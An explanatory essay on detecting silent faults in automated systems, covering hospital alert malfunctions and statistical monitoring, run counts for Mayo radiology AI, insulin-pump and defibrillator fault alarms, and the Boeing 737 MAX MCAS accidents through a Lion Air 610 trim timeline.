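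An extra 200 alerts a month is about seven a day across a whole hospital, whereas the antiplatelet fault at the Brigham added about 3,700 a day. Users therefore seem to report large surges promptly, but they may overlook small ones, as they do missing alerts.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospital software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one alert malfunction, and 19 reported malfunctions at least once a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changed codes or data fields, each mentioned by 18 officers. The sample is small, and the researchers call it unrepresentative. Officers who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. The survey shows that the Brigham was not unique, but it can't establish how common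 malfunctions are.

Twenty-four of the officers had learned of malfunctions from users and 14 had noticed them while using the software themselves, but only six had found any by reviewing reports on alert performance. Relying on users probably leaves many missing alerts undiscovered. Even when users know about a fault, the right people may not hear about it. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users at the Brigham often knew about malfunctions that software developers and patient safety leaders were mostly unaware of.

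Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, analysed a larger collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States. The most frequent causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in deciding what it should do, and new codes or terms. Sites again found malfunctions mainly through user reports. Many malfunctions produced unwanted alerts, but missing alerts were also common. Like the smaller collection, this one cannot include faults that nobody has noticed, so it probably understates the share of missing alerts.

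Small errors in a list of codes can trigger unwanted alerts or suppress necessary ones. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, including some of each kind, that involved the way a drug enters the body. For example, a rule meant for tablets might also count a skin cream that barely reaches the bloodstream.

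### Control charts on 226 rules

If users can't be relied on to notice, a control chart of each alert's firing rate might do better. Kassakian and colleagues tested such charts on five years of records from 226 rules in a widely used commercial system. Together the rules had been active for 8,300 alert-months, where an alert-month is one alert active for one month.

One of the researchers looked at a graph of every rule and picked out 21 with suspicious changes. To find the causes, the team checked edit records and work logs and talked to analysts, pharmacists and clinical staff. Four of the 21 rules had malfunctioned, eight had harmless explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine.

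Three of the malfunctions came from ordinary maintenance or the lack of it. An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin depended on a dummy entry in the drug list, and it almost stopped firing when a new list offered doctors the real entry instead. An alert reminding staff to record cancer patients' height stopped firing entirely because it applied to a department that no longer existed in the software. Staff switched off a flu vaccination alert after each flu season, and it stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it back on was on leave both times.

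The coronary alert began firing twice as often on the day that someone added more drugs to the list that should suppress it. The change should have made the alert fire less often, and the pharmacy specialists involved could not explain the increase. The firing rate later fell to slightly below its old level, also without explanation.

The researchers then applied control charts to the 154 rules whose firing rates had been steady enough. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious rules in this group, along with 44 others. Kassakian and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, since 18 is 29% of 62. However, those figures only measure how well the charts agreed with the expert's eye. Sorting the 62 flagged rules by what the investigation found gives a different result:

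| Result of the investigation | Flagged rules |
|---|---|
| Confirmed malfunction | 3 |
| Harmless explanation | 7 |
| No explanation found | 8 |
| Never investigated, because the graph had looked normal | 44 |

Only 3 of the 62 rules, or about 5%, were confirmed malfunctions. If all eight unexplained changes were also malfunctions, the share would rise to 18%. It could be higher still, because some of the 44 uninvestigated rules may have been faulty. The sensitivity is just as uncertain, because any malfunction the expert missed counted as a normal rule. A second expert agreed with the first on ten graphs, but this is reassuring only about obvious cases.

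Chance probably explains many of the 44. One of the tests flagged any rule with eight or more points in a row on the same side of the average. If the points are independent, this happens by chance about once in 255 points, or once every five years on a weekly chart. The researchers also used three other tests, each of which adds false alarms. They assumed that the number of patients to whom each rule applied varied by less than 20%, because measuring that number for every rule would have taken too much work.

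The yield was only 5%, but 62 flagged rules in five years is only about one investigation a month, though a live system would presumably flag some rules more than once. Finding the cause of a change years later was harder, because new settings overwrote the old ones. Kassakian and colleagues expect that investigators could explain changes more easily if they heard about them sooner. They estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two malfunctions a year.

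### Comparing detection algorithms

More elaborate methods might find faults that a simple chart misses. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six such methods on four alerts with known malfunctions at the Brigham. Five methods detected the faults in the lead-screening alert and a pneumococcal vaccine alert. The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, detected the amiodarone fault. The best method may therefore depend on the kind of fault, and a hospital doesn't know in advance which kind it will have. The test covered only four alerts, all of them faulty, so it gives little evidence of how many false alarms each method would produce in daily use.

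*Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring* (2017) deals with delay and false alarms. Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht tested several methods on 14 rules with 22 known changes, as if the counts were arriving day by day. Their own method first removes the weekly pattern, since alerts always drop at weekends. Then, for each possible day of change in the last 14 days, it calculates how much better the counts fit two averages, one before the change and one after, than a single average.

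The researchers also added artificial changes of different sizes to rules that had no real ones. The next table gives the average detection delay, in days, for three approaches. Each figure averages over every possible false-alarm setting, including useless ones that raise an alarm every day, so the delays are far shorter than a hospital could expect. Even random guessing averages about two days, so the figures are useful only for comparing methods.

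| Change in the firing rate | Random guessing | Standard Poisson method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 known changes | 1.88 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Doubles | 2.37 | 1.19 | 0.39 |
| Rises by a half | 1.97 | 1.88 | 0.82 |
| Rises by a fifth | 2.01 | 2.26 | 1.72 |
| Falls by a sixth | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.89 |
| Halves | 2.36 | 1.19 | 0.57 |

Large changes are easy to detect, but no method detects a rise of a fifth or a fall of a sixth within two weeks much better than guessing would. Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point, because if each of the Brigham's 201 alerts set off a false alarm on 1% of normal days, there would be about two false alarms a day.

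The known changes were apparently easier to find than most of the artificial ones. This may be because people had already noticed them, and people are more likely to notice large and sudden changes.

### Could a count have caught the amiodarone fault?

The amiodarone fault started small and grew gradually. The Brigham researchers' model predicted 33,293 alerts over the 39 months, or about 28 a day. All 9,774 missing alerts occurred in the last 27 months, an average of 12 a day. If the shortfall grew steadily from zero, it reached about 24 a day by the end, and the firing rate fell by roughly 3% of its normal level each month.

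A method that looks back only 14 days would have had to detect a fall of about 1.4% within its window, far less than the one-sixth fall that was already close to undetectable. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose a short window because firing rates drift for harmless reasons and old data can mislead. Their method therefore suits sudden faults but is nearly unable to detect a gradual one like this.

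A CUSUM of weekly counts with a fixed baseline would have detected the decline much sooner, typically about three months after it began if the counts followed a Poisson distribution, or about five months if clustering made their variance four times as large. By then, between 100 and 400 alerts would have been missing, instead of 9,774. The hospital would have learned of the fault 15 to 17 months after the code changed, rather than 39.

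This estimate assumes a steady decline and a stable normal rate. The Brigham's alerts tended to increase over time, and that growth would have hidden part of the fall unless the baseline allowed for it. The hospital would also have had to investigate a modest decline in one of 201 alerts.

During the fault's first year, no alerts were missing yet, so counting this alert could not have revealed the fault, and no patient had been affected. To catch the fault and repair the rule in that year, the hospital would have needed a different measurement, such as the number of patients the rule recognised as newly started on amiodarone. That number would have dropped to zero in November 2009.

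Testing could also have found the fault, but only if the tester had entered a new prescription and backdated it by a year. A test patient created before November 2009 would still have had code 40, so the alert would have appeared as normal. Wright and colleagues recommended in 2016 that hospitals retest existing rules after every related change or major upgrade, and use tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it.

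Kassakian and colleagues doubt that hospitals can retest every alert rule whenever any part of the software changes, because the changes are too frequent. In their system, for instance, staff often create and close departments, which exist mainly for billing and scheduling. This doubt is their main reason for wanting to monitor how often rules fire in live use.

### What override rates add

Hospitals also record how doctors and nurses respond to alerts. The override rate, the share of alerts they dismiss or ignore, might show that an alert has started firing for the wrong patients even when the number of alerts looks normal.

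Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt users at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. They left out warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Between January and June 2023, 11 of the alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Users overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

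One alert flagged that nobody had verified the medications a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in the six months, and users took no action 299,523 times. Pharmacists and physicians share responsibility for checking these medications, and the alert fired whenever a physician started before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time; it fired because of diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term record, not the reason for admission.

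Eight of the 11 alerts had fired at a stable rate throughout. A control chart would have shown nothing unusual, because these alerts were poorly designed rather than newly faulty. Statistical monitoring compares an alert with its own past, so it can't identify one that has been unhelpful since its first day, but a simple list of the most frequently overridden alerts can.

A doctor may override a valid alert out of habit, or because they have already dealt with the problem or plan to do so later, so an override doesn't prove that the alert was wrong. Override rates are also hard to interpret because regulation may require the hospital to keep showing some alerts that almost everyone dismisses. Mayo's experts found that about half of the interruptions related to regulatory or compliance requirements.

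High override rates also leave little room for a further increase. If doctors at the Brigham normally dismissed 75% of the antiplatelet alerts, and dismissed all the extra ones during the fault, the override rate would have risen to 93%. If they normally dismissed 99%, it would have risen only to 99.7%. In both cases the number of alerts nearly quadrupled, which is much easier to see. The override rate would probably have stayed the same during the lead-screening and amiodarone faults, because those faults stopped alerts from appearing and the rate counts only alerts that appear.

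### When the surroundings change

The other three of the 11 alerts became sharply more frequent during the Mayo study. One warned that a patient with an infection wasn't under the right isolation precautions. This alert surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost a tenth of all overridden alerts. The hospital's panel of more than 30 experts didn't know the alert well enough to explain the surge.

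Al Wahsh and colleagues therefore asked technical staff to inspect the rule and interviewed people who worked at the site. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. But around the time of the surge, Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against Covid-19 and had switched to precautions for high-risk patients. The alert had originally helped infection-control administrators monitor patients and was later extended to nurses. Many nurses at the site were new and considered this monitoring outside their job.

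Whether this was a malfunction depends on the definition. Kassakian and colleagues defined a malfunction as a rule no longer working as its designers intended, so an alarm caused by a correct rule reacting to new circumstances would count as false. Al Wahsh and colleagues used the word for any undesired output, which includes this surge. The share of alarms counted as real can therefore differ between studies even if the charts work equally well.

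The distinction hardly mattered to the nurses, who were getting many interruptions they couldn't use. The remedy was to show the alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting anyone. The rising count was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't indicate the cause. Mayo's staff found the cause by asking people about their work, which alert logs don't record.

### Counting how often clinical AI runs

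Hospitals have begun to apply the same methods to AI. Feng and colleagues proposed control charts for clinical AI in 2022, and by 2026 Mayo's radiology department was using them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the department monitors 17 algorithms it built. Most outline organs or blood vessels on scans. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, and staff receive a weekly email with the count for each.

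Two of these counts fell to zero. One was for an algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain. Mayo's software routes scans to algorithms based on a text description attached to each scan. Someone had changed the description, so this algorithm no longer received any scans. The amiodarone fault was of the same kind, but there the count declined over two years instead of stopping at once. Staff ran the algorithm on request until they corrected the routing. The other algorithm, which outlined the prostate for radiation treatment, stopped receiving scans because of a change in the technical infrastructure. The department retired it because a replacement was already in use.

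The nerve-pathway algorithm normally ran about 29 times a week, so its disappearance was obvious in its own count but would have gone unnoticed in the weekly total. Separate counts are less useful for the rarest algorithms. One runs only three times a week on average, so by chance it will have no runs in about one week out of 20.

Before the department expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often reported missing results themselves. Missing results were easier for them to notice than for the doctors at the Brigham because they were waiting for the results so they could finish their own reports. People can notice a missing action when they need it for their next step, though by then it has already delayed them.

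Radiologists can formally accept or reject some of the AI results. One week, the number of these responses was far higher than usual for an algorithm that measures body composition. A single new user, not the software, caused the increase by mistakenly responding to these results while looking for kidney stone measurements. The department improved its training materials because accepted results can enter the patient's record.

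The records also helped the department find a cause that was not clear from individual reports. Through much of 2024, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often. Staff then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which increased the median time from 19 minutes to 44. They reported many of the failures, but each looked different. The department did not find the main cause until it analysed a year of failures together. Most came from the very large images and thin slices produced by a new type of CT scanner. Cook's team then stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and developed a new model for them.

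A run count shows that an algorithm received and processed a scan, but not whether the result was correct. For three of the algorithms, the department keeps specialists' hand-corrected outlines and can compare them with the AI's originals. For most of the others, it relies on users to report bad results.

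## Insulin pumps and defibrillators that report their own faults

Someone who depends on an insulin pump or an implanted defibrillator may have only hours or days between the start of a fault and an injury, while a hospital can take weeks to investigate a change in how often an alert fires. Software can check these devices' records for signs of a fault and warn the patient. Because the records often show when the warning came and when harm followed, researchers can check whether people had time to act.

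### When the tube under the skin fails

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose, usually every five minutes, and a controller uses the readings to adjust the dose from a pump. A system that adjusts the dose after every five-minute reading does so 288 times a day. The insulin reaches the body through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends under the skin.

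The infusion set can come loose, leak or break. Glucose then rises and the controller increases the dose, but the extra insulin has no effect, so the controller increases the dose again. *Early Detection of Infusion Set Failure During Insulin Pump Therapy* (2016) describes rising glucose despite increased insulin as a frequent sign of set failure. Raising the dose can mask a small leak for a while, but not a complete failure.

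The controller can't directly detect whether insulin has entered the body. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that if someone takes off the pump without suspending it, the algorithm counts the insulin pumped out as delivered. The same error after an infusion set failure would make the controller overestimate the insulin in the body, so it might hold back further doses instead of continuing to increase its corrections.

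Modern pumps measure the pressure in the tube, but many faults don't trigger the pressure alarm, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. *Frequency and detection of insulin infusion site failure*, by Hughes, Douvas and colleagues, describes a survey of an online diabetes community in which 41.4% of respondents reported at least one failure a month. Respondents usually discovered these failures through high glucose, not a pump alarm. Because pump users have no reserve of long-acting insulin, prolonged high glucose can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

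### Detecting a failed infusion set

Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, looked for glucose and insulin rising together. Their algorithm compares the wearer's average glucose over the past hour with the average over the past 24 hours and adds up the excess. Like a CUSUM, the total returns to zero when the recent average falls below the baseline. The alarm sounds when three conditions are true at once:

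- the accumulated excess is above 100, measured in mg/dL times minutes,
- the estimated insulin in the blood has averaged at least 40% more over the past hour than over the past 24, and
- glucose is rising by more than 0.3 mg/dL a minute.

The first condition is easy to meet. If the past hour's average is 20 mg/dL above the baseline, the total reaches 100 in five minutes. The other two conditions must therefore provide most of the protection against false alarms.

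The researchers chose these thresholds using records from one group of patients and tested them on two others. In all three groups the users, not a controller, had set the doses.

| Group | Patients | Set failures | Share detected | False alarms per day | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to choose thresholds | 20 | 23 | 71.8% | 0.28 | 262 minutes |
| First test | 18 | 15 | 73.3% | 0.27 | 210 minutes |
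| Second test | 13 | 10 | 71.4% | 0.28 | 280 minutes |

Only the 73.3% figure matches a whole number of the listed failures (11 of 15), so the researchers may have counted some failures differently in the other two groups. The delays are also approximate, because nobody knew exactly when each set had failed. Engineers and clinicians generally took the last low point in glucose as the start.

When the alarm sounded, glucose had typically reached between 264 and 300 mg/dL, far above the usual upper target of 180. A much simpler alarm, which sounds whenever glucose reaches 305 mg/dL, did almost as well in the first test group. It also detected 73% of failures, took 225 minutes to do so, and gave 0.33 false alarms a day. Adding the insulin data made detection 15 minutes faster and prevented about a fifth of the false alarms. The comparison may understate the benefit, because earlier researchers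 had developed the simple alarm using this group's records.

Some of the missed failures might eventually have set off an alarm. The missed failures lasted 4.9 hours on average, compared with 10.6 hours for the detected ones, because clinical staff replaced faulty sets quickly.

Howsmon and colleagues report that the algorithm detected failures before the patients did, but they don't say how long before. In *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection Algorithms to Alert Patients*, Meneghetti, Dassau and colleagues (2021) report that their method detected 15 of 20 failures, on average about two hours before the wearer replaced the set, with only 0.08 false alarms a day. Two hours is a worthwhile gain, since replacing a set takes minutes. The study analysed past records, so it doesn't show how quickly people would respond to a real alarm.

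In a later trial, 19 people used Howsmon's algorithm live during two weeks of automated insulin delivery. Clinicians contacted them after each alarm to check whether the set had failed and help them replace it. The algorithm detected 22 of 25 failures and gave 0.22 false alarms a day. When researchers later applied it to data from two weeks in which the same people used pumps without automatic control, it detected 11 of 15 failures and gave 0.27 false alarms a day. Failures might be easier to detect under automatic control, because the controller raises the dose even if the wearer does nothing, but 40 failures are too few to establish a difference. The participants also had clinicians to prompt them, which most pump users don't.

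### False alarms after meals

A false alarm every few days may not sound like much, but infusion sets fail far less often. For someone whose set fails once a month, the published rates imply:

| Method | True alarms per month | False alarms per month | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howsmon and colleagues, 2017 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 8% |
| The live trial | 0.9 | 6.6 | 12% |
| Meneghetti and colleagues | 0.75 | 2.4 | 24% |

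The right response to almost any infusion fault is to put a new set into a fresh patch of skin. This saves time on diagnosis, but anyone who responds to a false alarm without checking wastes a set. A person who normally changes sets every three days uses about ten a month, and replacing one after every false alarm from the 2017 algorithm would add another eight.

Many of these false alarms would still be useful, because the wearer may well have needed more insulin even though the infusion set was working. Among patients who recorded their meals, 80.2% of false alarms came within two hours of eating, and the median glucose at a false alarm was 292 mg/dL. Howsmon and colleagues attribute most of them to meals for which people had taken too little insulin. But someone who has learned to expect an alarm after dinner may ignore one that means the set has failed, and the researchers warn that their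 method could still cause alarm fatigue.

The survey by Hughes and colleagues gives indirect evidence of the burden, since it measured infusion set failures rather than alarms. People with at least one failure a month had about 1.5 times the odds of feeling burned out and 2.2 times the odds of considering giving up the pump. The survey can't establish whether the failures or the burnout came first, because people who are burned out might take less care of their infusion sites.

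### Electrical noise that resembles a heartbeat

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart's electrical signals through a wire called a lead. If the heart beats dangerously fast, the device delivers a shock to restore a normal rhythm. A cracked lead can produce electrical noise that the ICD counts as heartbeats, a fault known as oversensing. If these false beats are fast enough for long enough, the patient gets a painful, needless shock.

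The Sprint Fidelis lead, made by Medtronic, was especially prone to cracking. In *Can we predict and prevent adverse events*, Ricci, Pignalberi and colleagues (2012) followed 414 patients with these leads for a median of 35 months, and 40 of the leads failed. Replacing a lead requires surgery, which has its own risks, so Medtronic advised against replacing leads that showed no sign of a fracture. Doctors had to catch each fracture before it caused a shock.

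Medtronic's lead integrity alert is software that doctors can download into an ICD already in a patient's chest. It counts sensed events, the signals that the ICD registers as heartbeats. Counting shocks, the system's interventions, would give no useful warning, because the first needless shock is the harm that the alert should prevent.

The original alert responded to either oversensing or a large rise in the lead's impedance, its resistance to electric current. Aboud and Clair (2020), in *Lead Integrity Alert Triggered by T-wave Oversensing*, describe a rule that requires at least two of three signs:

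- impedance well above or below the lead's calculated baseline,
- two or more short episodes of apparent rapid heartbeat, with intervals under 220 milliseconds, and
- at least 30 intervals under 140 milliseconds within three consecutive days.

An interval of 140 milliseconds corresponds to almost 430 beats a minute, faster than the heart's main pumping chambers can normally beat. A few dozen such intervals among roughly 300,000 heartbeats in three days are therefore suspicious.

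A partly broken wire may conduct normally until it bends, so a daily impedance measurement can easily miss the break. Counting is useful because it runs continuously. *Clinical performance of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead monitoring diagnostics* (Poole, Swerdlow and colleagues, 2022) reports on 34 failures in the part of the lead that senses and paces the heart. An alert that included oversensing detected 33 of them, while an impedance threshold detected nine.

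The alert also changes how the ICD responds to a fast rhythm. In the case that Aboud and Clair describe, the device originally required 18 short intervals out of 24 before it treated the rhythm as an emergency. The alert raises this to 30 out of 40. At 300 apparent beats a minute, the minimum detection time increases from 3.6 seconds to 6, so many short bursts of noise no longer cause a shock. The change delays the response to a real emergency by about 2.4 seconds, but gives the patient and clinic more time to deal with a broken lead.

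### How much warning patients had

In *Downloadable algorithm to reduce inappropriate shocks*, Swerdlow, Gunderson and colleagues (2008) tested the alert on data from 15,970 patients with Fidelis leads, 121 of whom had diagnosed lead fractures, and from 95 other leads with confirmed fractures. The alert gave at least three days' warning of needless shocks in 76% of patients, compared with 55% for the best impedance monitoring. The other 24% had less than three days' warning or none. There was one false alert per 372 patient-years.

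A prospective study by the same group, *Downloadable Algorithm to Reduce Inappropriate Shocks* (2010), compared 213 patients who had the alert with 213 who had only conventional daily impedance checks. All had confirmed fractures. In the alert group, 38% received at least one needless shock, compared with 70% of the others. The study also reports that 72% of the alert group either had no shock or had at least three days' warning before one, compared with 50% of the others. Subtraction gives a fuller picture:

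| Outcome | With the alert | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No needless shock | 62% | 30% |
| Shock after at least three days' warning | 10% | 20% |
| Shock with less than three days' warning | 28% | 50% |

About one patient in ten with the alert had at least three days' warning and still received a shock. For these patients, the problem was what happened after the warning. The study did not randomly assign patients, and those without the alert may have had less attentive clinics. The alert also made the ICD slower to deliver a shock, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from people responding to it.

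Some patients had no usable warning. Kallinen, Hauser and colleagues (2010), in *Lead integrity alert algorithm decreases inappropriate shocks*, followed patients at one heart centre in Minneapolis. A needless shock was the first sign of lead failure in four of 23 patients with the lead integrity alert and 18 of 26 without it. Patients who got needless shocks averaged three with the alert and 13 without it.

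The defibrillator lead alert's main advantage over infusion-set alarms is that it is rarely false. At one false alert per 372 patient-years, a patient will probably never experience one, while the 2017 insulin algorithm gave one every three or four days. The difference comes largely from the signals, since a healthy heart with a sound lead hardly ever produces a 140-millisecond interval, but every meal can raise both glucose and insulin.

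False alerts appear more common when clinics switch on every available lead alert. Poole and colleagues did this for 4,942 patients over an average of 19 months and recorded 124 alerts. The alerts detected all 48 confirmed lead failures, and only two of the 34 patients with sensing or pacing failures received unnecessary shocks. The other 76 alerts occurred about once per 105 patient-years. Of these, 17 indicated other problems with the lead system, and none of the 76 led to an unnecessary lead replacement. However, the alerts detected only 13.6% of leads that had moved out of place or pierced the heart wall.

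In the case Aboud and Clair report, the alert indicated a broken lead, but the lead was intact. The ICD was instead counting the electrical wave that follows each heartbeat as an extra beat, and it had delivered a needless shock two months before the alert. The alert prompted doctors to correct this fault by changing the sensing settings.

The thresholds can also miss a fault. One patient's ICD recorded 32 short intervals over five months. They would have met the rule only if nearly all of them had occurred within the same three days. His doctors suspected a lead failure but postponed surgery, partly because the alert had not gone off. Three weeks later, a heart monitor recorded two pauses in his heartbeat, the longer lasting nine seconds. If a doctor has another reason to suspect a lead, the lack of an alert is weak evidence that the lead is sound.

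### How quickly patients and clinics can respond

When the lead integrity alert triggers, the ICD immediately sounds a 30-second tone, which it repeats every four hours. With remote monitoring, it also sends data to Medtronic's network through a phone app or a home unit. The clinic can choose to get a call, text or email, or to leave the alert on a website for routine review.

The patient can't tell from the tone what is wrong, and it is only slightly louder than the background noise in a typical living room. In the Minneapolis study, eight of 25 patients whose tone sounded did not immediately hear or recognise it, even though the centre had demonstrated it to patients and their families. Repeating the tone every four hours gives patients more chances to notice it, but those who miss the first one lose some of the warning time.

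Ricci and colleagues found a median of 2.2 days between the first diagnostic sign of a lead failure and either harm or someone recognising the failure. For a quarter of patients, the interval was about seven hours or less. If a clinic checks alerts only on weekdays, an alert that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday may go unread until 9 a.m. on Monday, 2.6 days later, which is longer than the median interval. Medtronic recommends immediate attention when doctors suspect a lead fracture. Doctors don't have to replace the lead at once, because they can turn off the shocks while the patient is under observation in hospital.

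A lost connection can cause further delay. If the ICD can't send an alert, it tries again every three hours, and after 72 hours it sounds a tone to report the failed transmission. The lead alert's tone sounds even without a connection, but the clinic may not know anything is wrong unless the patient calls. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring*, an account of practice at Helsinki University Hospital, reports that the clinic set its alert for lost transmissions to three weeks. That is far too long to protect a patient whose lead has just cracked, though it may be reasonable for routine follow-up.

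Evidence on how much remote monitoring reduces needless shocks is mixed. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* (Lemmermöhle, Lackermair and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 94 lead failures in Munich. Needless shocks occurred in three of the 35 patients whose failure was found through a lead alert or remote monitoring, and in 16 of the other 59. But the researchers grouped patients by how the failure was detected, so a patient whose alert missed the fault and who then got a shock could have been counted in the comparison group. That would make alerts look better than they are.

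*Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate*, a larger study of a different lead, is less encouraging. Among 1,323 patients with remote care, 31 (2.3%) still had needless shocks, close to the 2.1% in the study as a whole. This comparison doesn't adjust for the age of the leads or how many failed, so it doesn't show that remote care was useless, but the 31 cases show that a connection to a clinic doesn't guarantee a response in time.

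Clinics must also handle many alerts unrelated to broken leads, such as those for irregular heart rhythms or fluid in the lungs. The Helsinki clinic keeps all lead-related alerts on where possible and switches off alerts that never result in action. Staff reassess alerts of unclear value within one to three months. The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* instead sorts alerts by urgency, with red for those that need an emergency or near-emergency response and yellow for those that need early but not urgent attention. In *The MOnitoring Resynchronization dEvices and CARdiac patiEnts (MORE-CARE) Randomized Controlled Trial*, researchers reduced the burden on patients by disabling every audible alert except those about the lead, the device or its programming.

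## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

In each of two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. The crews had minutes to respond, compared with a median of about two days for patients with a cracked defibrillator lead. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

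Flight recorders stored the direction and duration of trim commands, so investigators could reconstruct how the automation and the pilots counteracted each other. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), gives the fullest account of both Lion Air flights.

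### A wheel that turns in normal flight

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail, and tilting it pushes the nose up or down. On the 737, an electric motor tilts it through a range of about 17 degrees. A scale in the cockpit shows its position in units, with zero meaning fully nose down. Pilots run the motor with switches on their control wheels, and automatic systems can run it too. The trim wheels between the pilots turn whenever the stabiliser moves. Two cutout switches disconnect the motor, after which the pilots must turn the trim wheels by hand.

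The speed trim system, one of the automatic systems, helps to hold a steady speed when a pilot is flying by hand. It trims the nose down as the aircraft slows and up as it accelerates. According to KNKT, it acts most often during take-off, climb and go-around (an abandoned landing). Pilots of the 737 therefore get used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself shortly after take-off, which is when both accidents began.

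The direction in which the trim wheel turns can indicate a fault, though movement alone does not. If the wheel turns nose down while the aircraft is accelerating, the movement is not normal speed trim operation. To notice this, a pilot has to compare the wheel's direction with the trend in airspeed, and the captain's airspeed display was wrong on all three flights.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which it built into the speed trim system. In its original form, MCAS trimmed the nose down when

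- the autopilot was off,
- the flaps, which extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted, and
- one sensor measured an angle of attack above a threshold that depended on speed.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

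An uninterrupted MCAS command could move the stabiliser for about ten seconds. The first command on Lion Air 610 moved it from 6.1 units to 3.8. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but releasing them also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim.

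This design did not limit how many times the system could command the stabiliser to move. According to the FAA (2020), each command moved the stabiliser by a further increment, regardless of its current position, and a pilot's trim correction of any length allowed another command. When a sensor always read too high, each correction therefore allowed another unwanted command.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. The flight manual and the crews' training did not mention MCAS.

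### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft then left for Jakarta as flight 043.

As the plane took off, a motor called the stick shaker began vibrating the captain's control column to warn of a stall. It continued for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. The captain also got a warning that the two airspeed displays disagreed. He handed control to the first officer, then compared both displays with a standby instrument and concluded that his own display was wrong.

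An off-duty pilot in the cockpit then warned the crew that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column felt heavy. The captain noticed that the stabiliser trimmed nose down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming nose up. After this happened three times, he treated it as a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, but the unwanted trim returned almost immediately. He turned the motor off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

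The captain had found the remedy but had not identified the cause. In a safety report to the airline, he wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction" and that he suspected a difference in airspeed readings. Nobody had told him about MCAS, so he attributed the movement and its direction to a system he knew. His guess was sensible and partly right, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system and was acting on a false measurement.

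However, the captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned only the disagreeing displays and a warning light about control forces, not the stick shaker or the cutout switches, which he had returned to normal after landing. An engineer flushed the left-hand air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft. Airline staff acknowledged the captain's safety report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

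### Lion Air 610

The same false reading set off the stick shaker during flight 610's take-off. Warnings about airspeed and altitude followed, and the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude the radar showed. About two minutes after take-off, the crew retracted the flaps and the automatic nose-down trim began.

The next table adds up the commands in KNKT's timeline. Times are local to Jakarta, and durations are approximate because the timeline rounds them to whole seconds.

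| Period | Flaps | Automatic nose-down trim | Pilots' nose-up trim | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:22:33–6:23:05 | Up, then extending | 2 commands, 18 seconds in all | 10 seconds | 6.1 units, falling to 4.8 |
| 6:23:05–6:25:27 | Extended, then retracting | At least 6 commands of 1–2 seconds | 7 seconds | Not listed |
| 6:25:27–6:30:48, captain flying | Up | 21 commands, 96 seconds in all | About 120 seconds | 4.5–6.3 units after his corrections |
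| 6:30:49–6:31:54, first officer taking over | Up | 5 commands, 24 seconds in all | 13 seconds | 5.4 units, falling to 0.3 |

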